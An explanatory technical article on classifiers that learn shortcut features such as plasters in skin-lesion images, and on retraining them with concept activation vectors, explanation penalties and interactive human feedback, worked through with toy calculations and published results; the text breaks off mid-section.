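# Retraining classifiers away from shortcuts with concept directions and human feedback on explanations

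## Shortcuts, explanations and concept directions

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several classes. For example, it might label a photograph of a skin lesion "benign" or "malignant", or a film review "positive" or "negative". Most current classifiers are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the labels on a large set of examples, and the network can learn any regularity that helps with the matching, including some that have no valid bearing on the task. A watermark or a coloured plaster may happen to accompany one class in the training images, and a network that depends on it gives right answers for a medically invalid reason. Such a cue is a shortcut feature. If it is a removable object or trace in the data, it is also an artifact.

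One way to repair a network that relies on a shortcut is to train it further with information about which reasons for its predictions are wrong. This information can be a person's judgement that an explanation of a prediction points to the wrong thing, or a direction in the network's activations (the numbers its internal units output) that represents the shortcut feature.

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation as spurious if it links the label to an input feature that is irrelevant to the intended task, and a shortcut as a model's reliance on such a correlation to make decisions. Water behind a bird is therefore a spurious cue when the task is to recognise the bird, but a relevant one when the task is to recognise the habitat. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds living near water,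 from those introduced by data collection, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. A larger and more random sample would weaken the correlation with the signature but not the one with water.

Much of the literature calls the same fault the Clever Hans effect, after a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic but, as people discovered in 1907, was reading the examiner's body language (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*). The best-known machine example comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which examined two image classifiers with excellent test accuracy on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One, a neural network, based its "horse" decisions on the horse and rider. The other, an older type of model, relied mainly on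 a source tag in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, this older model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

### How training produces a shortcut

Skin lesion images provide a simple real-world example of a shortcut. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) used 21,654 images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), 19,372 of them benign and 2,282 malignant. About half of the benign images show a coloured plaster, while none of the malignant ones do.

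Suppose each image is reduced to two numbers. The lesion evidence a1 is 1 for a benign-looking lesion and -1 for a malignant-looking one, and the plaster evidence a2 is 3 with a plaster and 0 without. The network's score for "benign" is w1·a1 + w2·a2, and it classifies the lesion as benign if the score is positive. With weights w = (1, 1), a malignant lesion without a plaster has input (-1, 0) and scores -1, so the network classifies it correctly. Adding a plaster changes the input to (-1, 3) and raises the score to 2, so the network misclassifies the lesion as benign.

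The training data contain three kinds of image: benign with a plaster (1, 3), benign without (1, 0) and malignant without (-1, 0). The weights (1, 1) give them scores of 4, 1 and -1, and the sound weights (1, 0) give 1, 1 and -1. Every score is on the right side of zero, so both sets of weights classify all the images correctly. But training minimises a loss that keeps shrinking as correct scores move further from zero. This loss is usually the cross-entropy, which for a benign image with score s is log(1 + exp(-s)). For a benign lesion with a plaster, it is about 0.31 under the sound weights and 0.02 under (1, 1), so training increases w2. Only a malignant lesion with a plaster would counter this increase, with a loss of about 2.13 under (1, 1), and the training set contains no such image.

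Real networks have many more features available and tend to learn whichever are easy. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller, but it learned location. Geirhos and colleagues compare this with the "principle of least effort" in linguistics, and note that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. The 2024 survey adds that a shortcut feature can be the less noisy of the two signals, which makes it the better predictor on the data at hand. In the toy model, too, the plaster is the stronger signal, 3 against 1.

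### What ordinary test accuracy hides

Developers usually split their data at random into a training set and a test set. Both sets then contain the same correlations, so a rule that uses the plaster works on the test set for the same reason it worked on the training set. Geirhos and colleagues make the strong claim that the intended rule and the shortcut are impossible to tell apart on test data from the same distribution. Distinguishing them requires data that differ systematically from the training set.

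A partial remedy is to break the test result down by group, where the samples in a group share a class and either all have the shortcut feature or all lack it. Two classes and one shortcut feature make four groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, built several data sets in which two of the four groups are tiny. In the simplest, the classifier must tell whether a small square is dark or bright, and the brightness of the background nearly always predicts the answer.

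| Group | Training images | Validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Dark square, usual background | 392 | 98 |
| Dark square, unusual background | 8 | 2 |
| Bright square, unusual background | 8 | 2 |
| Bright square, usual background | 392 | 98 |

A network with ordinary training classified 195 of the 200 validation images correctly, or 97.5%. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the network did worst, was 0%. Average group accuracy, which counts each of the four groups equally, was 49.7%. The network must have got all four unusual validation images wrong, and one of the other 196, because no other outcome fits all three figures. On a test set with 400 images in each group, overall accuracy fell to 51.1%, little better than chance.

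The same network had classified all its training images correctly, including the sixteen unusual ones, which it had memorised. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) saw this on a larger scale in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, the paper behind the group-label method Group DRO. They pasted photographs of birds onto land and water backgrounds to make Waterbirds, now a standard benchmark. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Ordinary training reached at least 99.9% accuracy on the worst group of the training set. On the test set, it averaged 97.3% but reached only 60.0% on the worst group.

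Group metrics need samples in every group, but the ISIC images include no malignant lesions with plasters. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) therefore reports three groups for them: benign with a plaster, benign without one, and cancerous. The missing group would reveal the dangerous error of classifying a cancer as benign because of a plaster. Researchers fill the gap with a poisoned test set, into which they insert the shortcut feature to see whether predictions change. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) did this in two ways with VGG-16, a widely used image network. They first tested an artificial artifact, the words "Clever Hans" written into some training images of one class. When they wrote the words into every test image, accuracy dropped from 86.9% to 19.1%. For plasters, they cut real ones out of images and pasted them into others.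 The accuracy of a separately trained network fell less, from 80.1% to 71.5%. Some of this smaller drop may not be due to the shortcut, because a pasted plaster can cover part of the lesion and hide evidence that any model would need.

### Attribution maps and concept activation vectors

Researchers can measure accuracy on a poisoned test set to check whether a model depends on an artifact they already suspect. To discover unsuspected artifacts, and to give a training procedure something to act on, they use descriptions of how the model turns inputs into outputs.

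An attribution map gives each part of an input a score that estimates how much it contributed to the model's output. The simplest attribution map is the input gradient, which is the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel's value. A large derivative means a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. In the toy model, the gradient equals the weights, (1, 1), for every lesion, with or without a plaster.

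Other maps divide the score itself among the pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method of Lapuschkin and colleagues, passes the output backwards through the network so that the shares of all pixels add up to the score. For the malignant lesion with a plaster, (-1, 3), it would assign -1 to the lesion and 3 to the plaster, which sum to the score of 2. For the same lesion without a plaster, the shares are -1 and 0, and the map looks sound. The classifier still puts weight on plasters, but the map shows this only when the image contains one, so a person who checks only a few maps can easily miss the fault.

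Pixel maps have another weakness, which *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) shows with medical images. A slight shift in colour or brightness from a different scanner has no specific location in the picture, unlike a plaster or a ruler, so nobody can draw a mask (a marking of the part of an input that the model should or should not use) around it. Even an artifact with clear edges may lie on top of the lesion.

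A concept activation vector, or CAV, represents a concept as a direction in a network's activations rather than as a region of pixels. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced CAVs in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To compute one, they collect images that contain the concept and images that do not, record the network's activations for both sets at a chosen layer, and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. In some of their experiments, 30 images of the concept were enough. The classifier's decision boundary is a flat surface in the space of activations, and the CAV is the vector perpendicular to it. The human input is one yes-or-no label per image for whether the artifact is present.

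With v for a CAV of length 1, a for the activations and h(a) for the class score that the rest of the network computes from them, the sensitivity of the score to the concept is

S = ∇h(a) · v,

the rate at which the score changes as the activations move along v. If the toy model's two numbers are the activations and v = (0, 1) is the plaster direction, then S = (1, 1) · (0, 1) = 1. A model that ignored plasters would have S = 0. Where the input gradient gives one number per pixel, this gives one number for the whole concept.

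The correction depends on v pointing along the concept, and this can fail in at least two ways. One is a careless choice of images. Suppose all the images with plasters are benign, at (1, 3), while those without are half benign, at (1, 0), and half malignant, at (-1, 0). The average of the plaster images minus the average of the others is (1, 3). This direction contains some lesion evidence, so correcting along it would damage knowledge the model should keep. Delzer and Bender therefore take both sets from a single class. With only benign images, the difference is (0, 3), which lies along the plaster concept alone.

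The other problem is with the linear classifier. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) warn in *From Hope to Safety* that the direction that best separates two clouds of points may not point from one to the other. Suppose the lighting varies from image to image and adds the same amount n to both activations. Benign lesions then lie at (1 + n, n) without a plaster and at (1 + n, 3 + n) with one. If n varies widely, the best classifier uses a2 - a1, because the lighting cancels out, and its normal points along (-1, 1). That is 45 degrees away from the direction in which a plaster moves the activations. The difference between the two averages is still (0, 3) if the lighting varies in the same way in both sets. To fix the problem, Dreyer and colleagues compute the vector from the covariance between activations and artifact labels, which gives the same direction as that difference.

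### Why retrain instead of deleting the affected samples

Anyone who can label the images with plasters could also delete them and train a new network on the rest. Anders and colleagues call this the most naive approach. They object that deletion also discards the images' valid content, which hurts most when data are scarce, and that the original training may have been very expensive. For ISIC, deletion would remove about 9,700 images, some 45% of the collection. Deletion also requires that some images be free of the shortcut feature, but if that feature is the colour cast of one hospital's scanner, every image has some colour cast.

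Continuing to train the old network on the cleaned data would take less compute, but the toy model suggests why this can fail. Once the plasters are gone, a2 is 0 in every remaining image, so the loss does not depend on w2 and training leaves it at 1. Removing the shortcut therefore requires either training from scratch or a method that acts on w2 directly.

Still, deleting the plaster images from the training set is a respectable baseline. Rieger and colleagues tested it using F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of cancers a model finds with the share of its alarms that are right. On test images without plasters, a network trained on all the images scored 0.56, and one trained without the plaster images scored 0.59. A network trained on all the images with a penalty for using the plasters did slightly better, at 0.61.

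Methods that act directly on a model's wrong reasons come from two lines of work. The first uses human feedback. In 2017 Ross and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalizes large input gradients in regions a person has marked as irrelevant. Explanatory interactive learning (XIL) later made such corrections part of a loop in which a user sees predictions with their explanations and objects to the wrong ones, and the model is updated. The second line uses statistics, because reading explanations one at a time is slow. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups the attribution maps of a whole data set by similarity, and found that reliance on the source tag appeared as separate clusters among the horse pictures. Anders and colleagues extended SpRAy to collections with millions of images. Their method, class artifact compensation, computes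 a CAV from the samples SpRAy singles out and uses it to correct the network in activation space.

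## Penalizing attention to the wrong parts of an input

A person who sees in an attribution map that a network relies on a plaster can draw a mask over the plaster and train the network again, with a loss that also depends on the mask. Rieger and colleagues write such a loss in a general form that covers most methods of this kind:

total loss = L(f(x), y) + λ · L_expl(expl(x), target)

L is the ordinary task loss, usually the cross-entropy between the network's output f(x) and the label y. The term expl(x) is an explanation of that output, such as an attribution map, and the target is what the person thinks the explanation should look like. L_expl measures the gap between the two, and λ sets its weight. For a plaster the target is zero importance, which makes the second term a right-reason penalty. Training uses the derivatives of the loss, so the explanation method has to be differentiable.

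### The "right for the right reasons" loss

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used the input gradient as the explanation. For N examples with D inputs each and K classes, their loss, known as RRR, is

−Σn Σk y_nk · log ŷ_nk + λ1 · Σn Σd (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σk log ŷ_nk)² + λ2 · Σi θi².

The first term is the cross-entropy, where y_nk is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the probability the network assigns to that class. In the second term, x_nd is one input of example n, such as a pixel, and the mask A_nd is 1 if a person has marked that input as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how sensitive the sum of the log-probabilities over the classes is to a small change in that input. The third term is a standard penalty that keeps the network's weights θ small.

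The loss does not penalize gradients on relevant inputs, because nobody knows in advance how large they should be. An example whose mask is all zeros adds nothing to the second term, so people need to annotate only some of the data.

Developers normally choose a training setting by validation accuracy, but this is unreliable for λ1 because the validation set contains the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ1 until the first two terms are roughly equal, which meant a value of 1,000 in most of their experiments. A value ten times larger or smaller made little difference. With a far larger value, the labels no longer affected training and the network's predictions were random.

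Their main image test was Decoy MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. With ordinary training, the network reached 55% accuracy on the test set. When masks marked the squares as regions to ignore, it reached 96%, the same as on digits without squares.

### What confidence does to the penalty

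Some later work defines the penalty with a different gradient. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues write RRR with the gradient of the cross-entropy itself, and the toy skin-lesion classifier shows why this matters. Its score w1·a1 + w2·a2 gives "benign" a probability of p = 1/(1 + exp(−score)). Let y be 1 for a benign lesion and 0 for a malignant one, and let the mask cover the plaster input a2. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to a2 is (p − y)·w2, so the penalty is

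(p − y)² · w2².

For a benign lesion and w2 = 1, the penalty is 0.16 at p = 0.6 but only 0.0001 at p = 0.99, even though the classifier depends on plasters equally in both cases. The penalty is so small at p = 0.99 because the prediction is confident and correct, and the shortcut helps make it so on training images with plasters.

The effect can reverse the correction. A benign lesion with a plaster, at (1, 3), scores 4 under the weights (1, 1), which gives p = 0.98 and a penalty of about 0.0003. Raising w2 to 2 makes the prediction more confident and cuts the penalty roughly a hundredfold. Training on this term would therefore strengthen the shortcut, and a larger λ would strengthen it more. Masking a2 in the images without plasters would pull w2 down, since their p does not depend on w2, but those images have no plaster pixels to mark.

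The original RRR loss avoids this. With two classes, the summed log-probabilities are log p + log(1 − p), and their derivative with respect to a2 is (1 − 2p)·w2. The square of this derivative grows with confidence and is zero only at p = 0.5, when the classifier is undecided. Ross and colleagues say they chose the sum because it gave slightly more stable results than the log-probability of the predicted class alone. The derivative of that alternative is (1 − p)·w2 when the classifier predicts "benign", so it too would fade for a confident model.

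Pahde and colleagues use another remedy in their experiments. They take the gradient of the predicted logit, which is the raw score before its conversion into a probability, and penalize the cosine similarity between the gradient's absolute values and the mask M:

|∇f| · M / (‖∇f‖ · ‖M‖).

The values below are for benign lesions and the weights (1, 1).

| Penalized quantity | Toy formula | p = 0.6 | p = 0.99 |
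|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient of the cross-entropy | (p − 1)² · w2² | 0.16 | 0.0001 |
| Squared gradient of the summed log-probabilities | (1 − 2p)² · w2² | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Squared gradient of the logit | w2² | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine of logit gradient and mask | w2 / √(w1² + w2²) | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The cosine depends only on the ratio of w1 to w2, so training can lower it by raising w1 as well as by lowering w2. With weights (10, 1), the cosine is 0.10. The plaster still adds 3 points to the score, but this no longer outweighs the lesion.

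### Penalties on contributions and on deeper layers

All these losses contain a gradient, so minimizing them requires the gradient of a gradient. According to Rieger and colleagues, this more than doubles the memory that training needs. Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), instead penalizes the contribution of a group of pixels that the user selects, such as those of the plaster. It passes the image forward through the network and splits each layer's output into a part β from the group and a part γ that covers everything else. At the last layer, β + γ equals the class score. The penalty is the absolute difference between β and its target, which is zero for a plaster.

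In the toy model, the plaster contributes w2·a2 = 3 and a benign lesion contributes 1. Pahde and colleagues use a version of CDEP that compares these two contributions. Here it gives e³/(e³ + e¹) = 0.88, and this value stays large when the prediction is confident.

On the ISIC skin images, CDEP did slightly better than deleting the plaster images. Rieger and colleagues found that RRR lowered F1 on test images without plasters from 0.56 to 0.46. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RRR, because memory limits forced them to use small batches and left little room for tuning. On Decoy MNIST, RRR reached 99.0% accuracy and CDEP 97.2%. CDEP also works on text. After Rieger and colleagues altered film reviews so that "she" signalled a positive review and "he" a negative one, CDEP raised accuracy on unbiased test sentences with these pronouns from 64.2% to 78.0%.

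Another variant moves the penalty from the pixels to a deeper layer. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a coarse attribution map from a network's last convolutional layer, where each unit still corresponds to a region of the image but responds to larger structures than single pixels. The method averages the gradient of the class score over each channel of that layer, weights the channels by these averages, adds them up and keeps the positive values. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) kept the RRR formula but took the derivatives with respect to this layer instead of the input.

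The researchers applied the penalty to photographs of sugar beet leaf discs, some infected with a fungus, lying on a nutrient gel. One network used hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths beyond visible light, and classified 99% correctly, largely by using the gel. After training with masks over the background, its accuracy was 95% and its explanation maps highlighted the leaf, often the diseased spots. When the researchers replaced the background in the test images with the average colour of the whole image, the uncorrected network's accuracy fell to 50% and the corrected network's to 82%. A second network, trained on ordinary colour images, kept using the background at every penalty setting they tried. The leaf tissue in those images provided less evidence of infection, and the penalty could not add more.

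### Flat at the training images, steep between them

A gradient describes the network only very close to one input. Suppose a more flexible version of the toy classifier uses the score a1 + g(a2), with g(a2) = a2² − 2a2³/9. This curve rises from 0 at a2 = 0 to 3 at a2 = 3, and its slope is zero at both points. Every training image has one of these two values of a2, so every gradient penalty on a2 is zero. But a plaster adds 3 points to the score, and the classifier still labels a malignant lesion with a plaster as benign. A contribution penalty such as CDEP would penalize those 3 points.

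*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* presents this as the main weakness of such penalties. In a two-dimensional example, a small network trained with a gradient penalty did not respond to the forbidden input at each training point, but its decision boundary curved between the points. Only strong smoothing, which keeps all the weights small, straightened the boundary. Smoothing also weakens the network's response to valid evidence, so it can reduce accuracy.

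The paper's alternative is to change the masked pixels and demand that the answer stay right:

loss(x, y) + α · max loss(x + ε·m, y),

where m is the mask, ε is a change of at most κ per pixel, and the maximum is over all such changes. This tests a whole region around each image instead of a single point. It works less well when the mask covers many pixels, because the search for the worst change becomes difficult. The paper illustrates this with a regression in which D irrelevant inputs equal the answer and one relevant input is a noisy copy of it, with noise variance 1/K. Training with random changes gives the relevant input a weight of K/(K + D). For K = 10, that is 0.5 with ten irrelevant inputs and 0.01 with 990. Combining perturbations with a gradient penalty worked best and cut the error rate by 20–90% compared with the best earlier method.

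### Whether better maps mean better models

The curve g is a small example of the general objection that training can make a network's attribution maps acceptable without changing what the network uses. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) links this objection to earlier work showing that people can manipulate attribution maps without a matching change in the model's behaviour, by attacking the input or by training the model to display misleading maps. The paper also cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target.

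Some of the skin-lesion results fit the objection. When Pahde and colleagues applied RRR to the VGG-16 network that relied on the inserted words "Clever Hans", the share of attribution on the words fell from 76.3% to 12.0%, but accuracy on the poisoned test set rose only from 19.1% to 32.4%, compared with 85.4% on the original test set. In ResNet-18, another common image network, the share fell less, from 37.6% to 16.9%, yet accuracy on the poisoned set rose from 35.6% to 75.7%. A developer could not have told from the maps alone which of the two corrections had worked.

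Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, looked for the link on chest X-rays. In one task, 90% of the training patients with an enlarged heart came from one hospital, and the test set reversed the pattern. In the other, the disease was pneumonia and the shortcut was the direction from which the X-ray was taken. They measured AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. They also measured how much the input gradient overlaps with the mask of relevant regions, where 1 is a perfect match. GradMask, a method related to RRR, penalizes the gradient of the difference between the two logits. "Masked images" means ordinary training with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. "Activation matching" penalizes differences between the network's activations for the full image and for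 the shuffled one.

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Masked images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Activation matching | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |

On the pneumonia task, GradMask produced the best maps, but its model performed no better than chance. The best model came from activation matching, although its maps were slightly worse than those from ordinary training. Maps and accuracy had improved together on an artificial task with a clearly separate shortcut, so the success of RRR on Decoy MNIST may be weak evidence of how well it would work on real images.

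*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) raised the further possibility that the masks contribute nothing. It examined two methods for visual question answering, where a model answers a question about a picture. Both methods train the model's gradients to favour the image regions people consider important. The typical answers in the test set differ from those in the training set, so guessing from the wording of the question fails. One of the methods, HINT, raised test accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2%, but it reached 48.0% with the human importance scores inverted and 48.1% with random scores. Accuracy on the training set fell by more than ten points in each case. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra loss merely disrupted the model's guessing. They reached 48.9% with no human input by training the model to give every answer a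 score of zero on a fixed 1% of the data.

Reich and Schultz (2024) argue in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* that such tests are unfair. The image features given to the models often lack the relevant object, so attending to the right place helps little. When this was corrected, the methods were much more effective.

A random-mask control can also come out in favour of the masks. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, combined four objectives and raised accuracy on a shifted test set of computer-generated scenes from 36.8% to 43.8%. With random masks it fell to 33.3%. Each objective also helped alone:

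| Objective | What the loss asks for | Gain alone (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The right answer from the relevant regions only | 4.1 |
| Uncertainty | Equal probabilities for all answers when the relevant regions are missing | 1.5 |
| Invariance | No attribution on irrelevant regions | 2.1 |
| Alignment | An attribution map with high cosine similarity to the mask | 4.8 |

The first two objectives use the mask to make new training inputs, and the last two use it to evaluate attribution maps. Ying and colleagues then found that a map's resemblance to the human one was related to accuracy only when the map was also faithful, which they checked by removing or keeping the regions it highlighted. Among faithful maps, answers were correct about 90% of the time for those closest to the human map and about 12.5% of the time for those furthest from it. Among unfaithful maps, resemblance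 had essentially no relation to accuracy.

### A controlled comparison of the four objectives

Dembinsky and colleagues tested the same four objectives on images with a known shortcut. They pasted garments from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, onto photographs of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10. The network had to classify the garment into one of ten classes. The shortcut was a coloured square in the upper-left corner, a type of background paired with the garment, or a colour cast over the whole image. It matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images, depending on the version. One test set kept this correlation. In the other, the shortcut matched the label in 10% of the images, the rate expected by chance.

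They trained two architectures, a ResNet18 from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on a large image collection. The attribution penalties used input gradients, normalized so that the penalty depended only on how the gradients were distributed over the image. A confident prediction therefore could not make the penalty vanish, so there must be another explanation for the results below.

Sufficiency, which amounts to extra training on images of the garment alone, improved accuracy on the randomized test set by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. Invariance and alignment improved it by at most 1.6 points, though they raised the share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 points on average. The accuracy gains are somewhat overstated because the researchers chose λ for each objective by its accuracy on the randomized test set, and a developer with such data would have other options.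 The improvements were largest where the shortcut was strongest, and none of the objectives helped noticeably on images without a shortcut. The uncertainty objective rarely helped. The full combination was not reliably better than its parts, contrary to what Ying and colleagues had found.

To see what the networks used, Dembinsky and colleagues also tested them on images that contained only the garment or only the shortcut. Sufficiency shifted ResNet18's reliance towards the garment most consistently, especially with coloured squares and strongly correlated backgrounds. Invariance and alignment produced smaller, less regular shifts. They did improve the maps, but mainly those from gradient-based methods, like the one used in training. Maps from methods that hide parts of the image and measure how the output changes, such as occlusion, improved less. The vision transformer showed the same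 overall pattern, with less room for improvement.

The faithfulness of an explanation map also did not show whether a network had stopped using the shortcut, because a map can be faithful by correctly showing that the network uses it. The researchers measured faithfulness by altering pixels in the order a map ranked them and recording how soon the prediction changed. When backgrounds matched the label 95% of the time, sufficiency made ResNet18 more accurate and more reliant on the garment, but the maps from all six explanation methods became less faithful.

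This is strong evidence that an improved map does not guarantee that the model has been corrected, but weaker evidence that attribution penalties are useless. The images are synthetic, and the study used only one kind of map for training. Alignment was the best single objective for Ying and colleagues, whose models received a list of detected objects instead of pixels. A penalty may work better on a few meaningful inputs than on thousands of pixels, though no experiment in either paper isolates this difference.

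### Why a colour cast defeats a mask

Every objective performed poorly on the colour casts. A mask helps by separating the pixels that carry the shortcut from those that carry valid evidence, but a cast tints both. When sufficiency removes the background, the garment keeps its tint, so the new training image still pairs the shortcut with the label it predicts. An attribution penalty works little better, because it penalizes reliance only on pixels outside the garment, and the network can still use the tint inside it. The attribution map then looks perfect even though the prediction depends on the colour. Better masks, whether drawn by people or generated by software, would not change this.

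Rieger and colleagues faced the same problem in a version of MNIST where each digit has its own colour in training and the colours are inverted in the test set. Ordinary training and RRR both scored 0.2% on the test set. They then used CDEP without a region mask, penalizing the contributions of single pixels, which can carry colour but not shape, but not those of groups of pixels. Accuracy rose to 31.0%, well above the 10% expected from random guessing but far below the 97.2% that CDEP had reached on Decoy MNIST. This method also requires that the shortcut, but not the valid evidence, be visible in a single pixel, which is rarely the case outside such toy data. Penalties on activations along a concept direction do not require the shortcut to have a location.

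## The interactive loop in which users mark wrong reasons

A right-reason penalty needs masks, and Ross and colleagues supplied theirs before training. In explanatory interactive learning (XIL), users instead supply corrections in response to the model's explanations.

The interactive loop extends active learning, in which a program picks unlabelled samples and asks a person to label them. A label cannot correct a model that gives the right answer for a wrong reason. *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of correcting reasons to EluciDebug, an email sorter from 2015. EluciDebug showed users which words it relied on and let them change each word's weight directly. A neural network has no single weight for a plaster in an image, so it has to be trained further to apply the user's correction.

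Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, divide the loop into four steps:

1. **Select:** choose one or more samples, at random or by some rule.
2. **Explain:** show the user the model's prediction and an explanation, such as an attribution map.
3. **Obtain:** collect the user's correction of the label, the explanation or both.
4. **Revise:** convert the correction into a form the training procedure can use, and update the model.

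The loop repeats until the model is good enough or the budget for questions runs out.

### One round of CAIPI

*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019) introduced the framework and a method called CAIPI. CAIPI gets its explanations from LIME, which switches parts of an input on and off, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The parts with non-zero weights in this linear model form the explanation.

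If both the prediction and the explanation are right, the user does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the correct label and can ignore the explanation. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the user marks the parts that should not have counted. CAIPI then makes c copies of the sample for each marked part, alters that part in every copy and keeps the label. It adds these counterexamples to the training set.

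The toy skin-lesion classifier can go through one round, starting from the weights (1, 1).

In the selection step, active learning often picks the sample with the least certain prediction. The predicted probability of "benign" is 0.98 for a benign lesion with a plaster, 0.73 for one without, and 0.27 for a malignant lesion without a plaster. The usual rule would therefore pick an image without a plaster, whose explanation looks sound. *Machine Guides, Human Supervises* (2020) uses the term "narrative bias" for the false impression of a model that such choices can give. To avoid this, it proposes showing the user an explanation of the whole model and letting the user choose the samples. In this example, a random draw picks the benign lesion with a plaster, (1, 3).

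*Explain.* The prediction is "benign", with contributions of 1 from the lesion and 3 from the plaster.

*Obtain.* The user accepts the label and marks the plaster as irrelevant.

In the revise step, the software has to replace the plaster with something. If it paints over the plaster with skin, the copy is (1, 0). The score of this copy does not depend on w2, so training on it cannot lower w2. If the software fills the area with random colours, some copies will get values that count against "benign". A copy at (1, -3) has a score of -2 and a loss of 2.13, compared with 0.02 for the original image. One gradient step of size 0.1 on the two images lowers w2 from 1 to 0.74 and raises w1 to 1.09. With further training on this pair, w2 approaches 0, because the sum of the two losses is lowest at w2 = 0 for any w1.

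Teso and Kersting justify counterexamples with a similar argument for linear classifiers. If copies that differ only in the irrelevant part must all get the same score, the weight on that part has to be zero. They also let the software take the replacement from another sample of the same class. In the toy data this gives only (1, 3) or (1, 0), and neither lowers w2.

### Counterexamples compared with penalties

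The same mark on the plaster could serve as the mask in a right-reason penalty. Unlike a penalty, counterexamples work with any classifier and any explanation method, but they require software that can alter the marked part without damaging the rest of the image.

Counterexamples also have to outweigh the uncorrected data. Suppose the training set has ten benign images with plasters, the user corrects one of them, and w1 stays at 1. Adding a single copy at (1, -3) then leaves w2 at about 0.55, while adding ten would bring it to zero. A penalty of 100·w2² on the one corrected image would bring w2 down to 0.04. The toy model overstates the penalty's effect, because the model's gradient is the same for every image, unlike that of a real network.

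Teso and Kersting compared counterexamples with the RRR penalty on Fashion-MNIST images with corner squares like those in Decoy MNIST. A simulated user corrected every training image. Without corrections, a small network reached 48.2% accuracy on the test set. One counterexample per image raised this to 82.1%, five raised it to 85.8%, and the RRR penalty raised it to 85.3%. Adding five counterexamples per image makes the training set six times as large.

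A second experiment used tiny coloured images that fit either both of two rules or neither, so the labels could not show which rule was intended. One rule was that the four corners have the same colour, and the other was that the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. Corrections based on one rule steered a linear classifier towards it when training favoured solutions with few features. Without that preference, the corrections had little effect because the classifier could keep using both rules.

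### A plant biologist's correction

The sugar beet study by Schramowski and colleagues, whose networks relied on the nutrient gel around the leaves, is the best-known use of XIL on a scientific problem. The data set has 2,410 samples, 504 from healthy plants and 1,906 from plants the researchers had infected. Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. The team photographed each leaf disc on five consecutive days and put all pictures of a disc in either the training set or the test set, so that the network could not succeed by recognising individual leaves.

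An accuracy of 99% seemed too good for such a hard task, so the researchers applied a form of SpRAy to the Grad-CAM maps of the test images. They found that the network used one strategy for each class. It relied on the leaf in healthy samples and on the gel in infected ones. The gel reflected light differently around infected leaves, so the cue was real, but it would be useless in a field.

A plant physiologist examined the predictions and maps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason. The researchers turned this one decision into a mask for every sample and retrained the network from its starting weights with the penalty. The interaction could be much shorter than in the loop as described because one rule covered the whole data set and software could separate leaf from background.

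How much the correction helped depends on the test. The corrected network led by 32 points when the researchers replaced the background with the average colour of the whole image, but by only 6 points (87% against 81%) when they used the average colour of the background itself. The second colour may have left part of the cue in place. The researchers also chose the strength of the penalty by looking at the resulting maps, which is risky because maps and accuracy are only loosely related.

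### Six methods on the same data

Friedrich and colleagues compared counterexamples with five methods that change the loss. Three are forms of RRR: the original, which uses input gradients; a version that uses Grad-CAM maps; and RBR, which uses influence functions, which involve second derivatives. The other two are CDEP and HINT, and HINT rewards attention to the right region. All samples had simulated masks.

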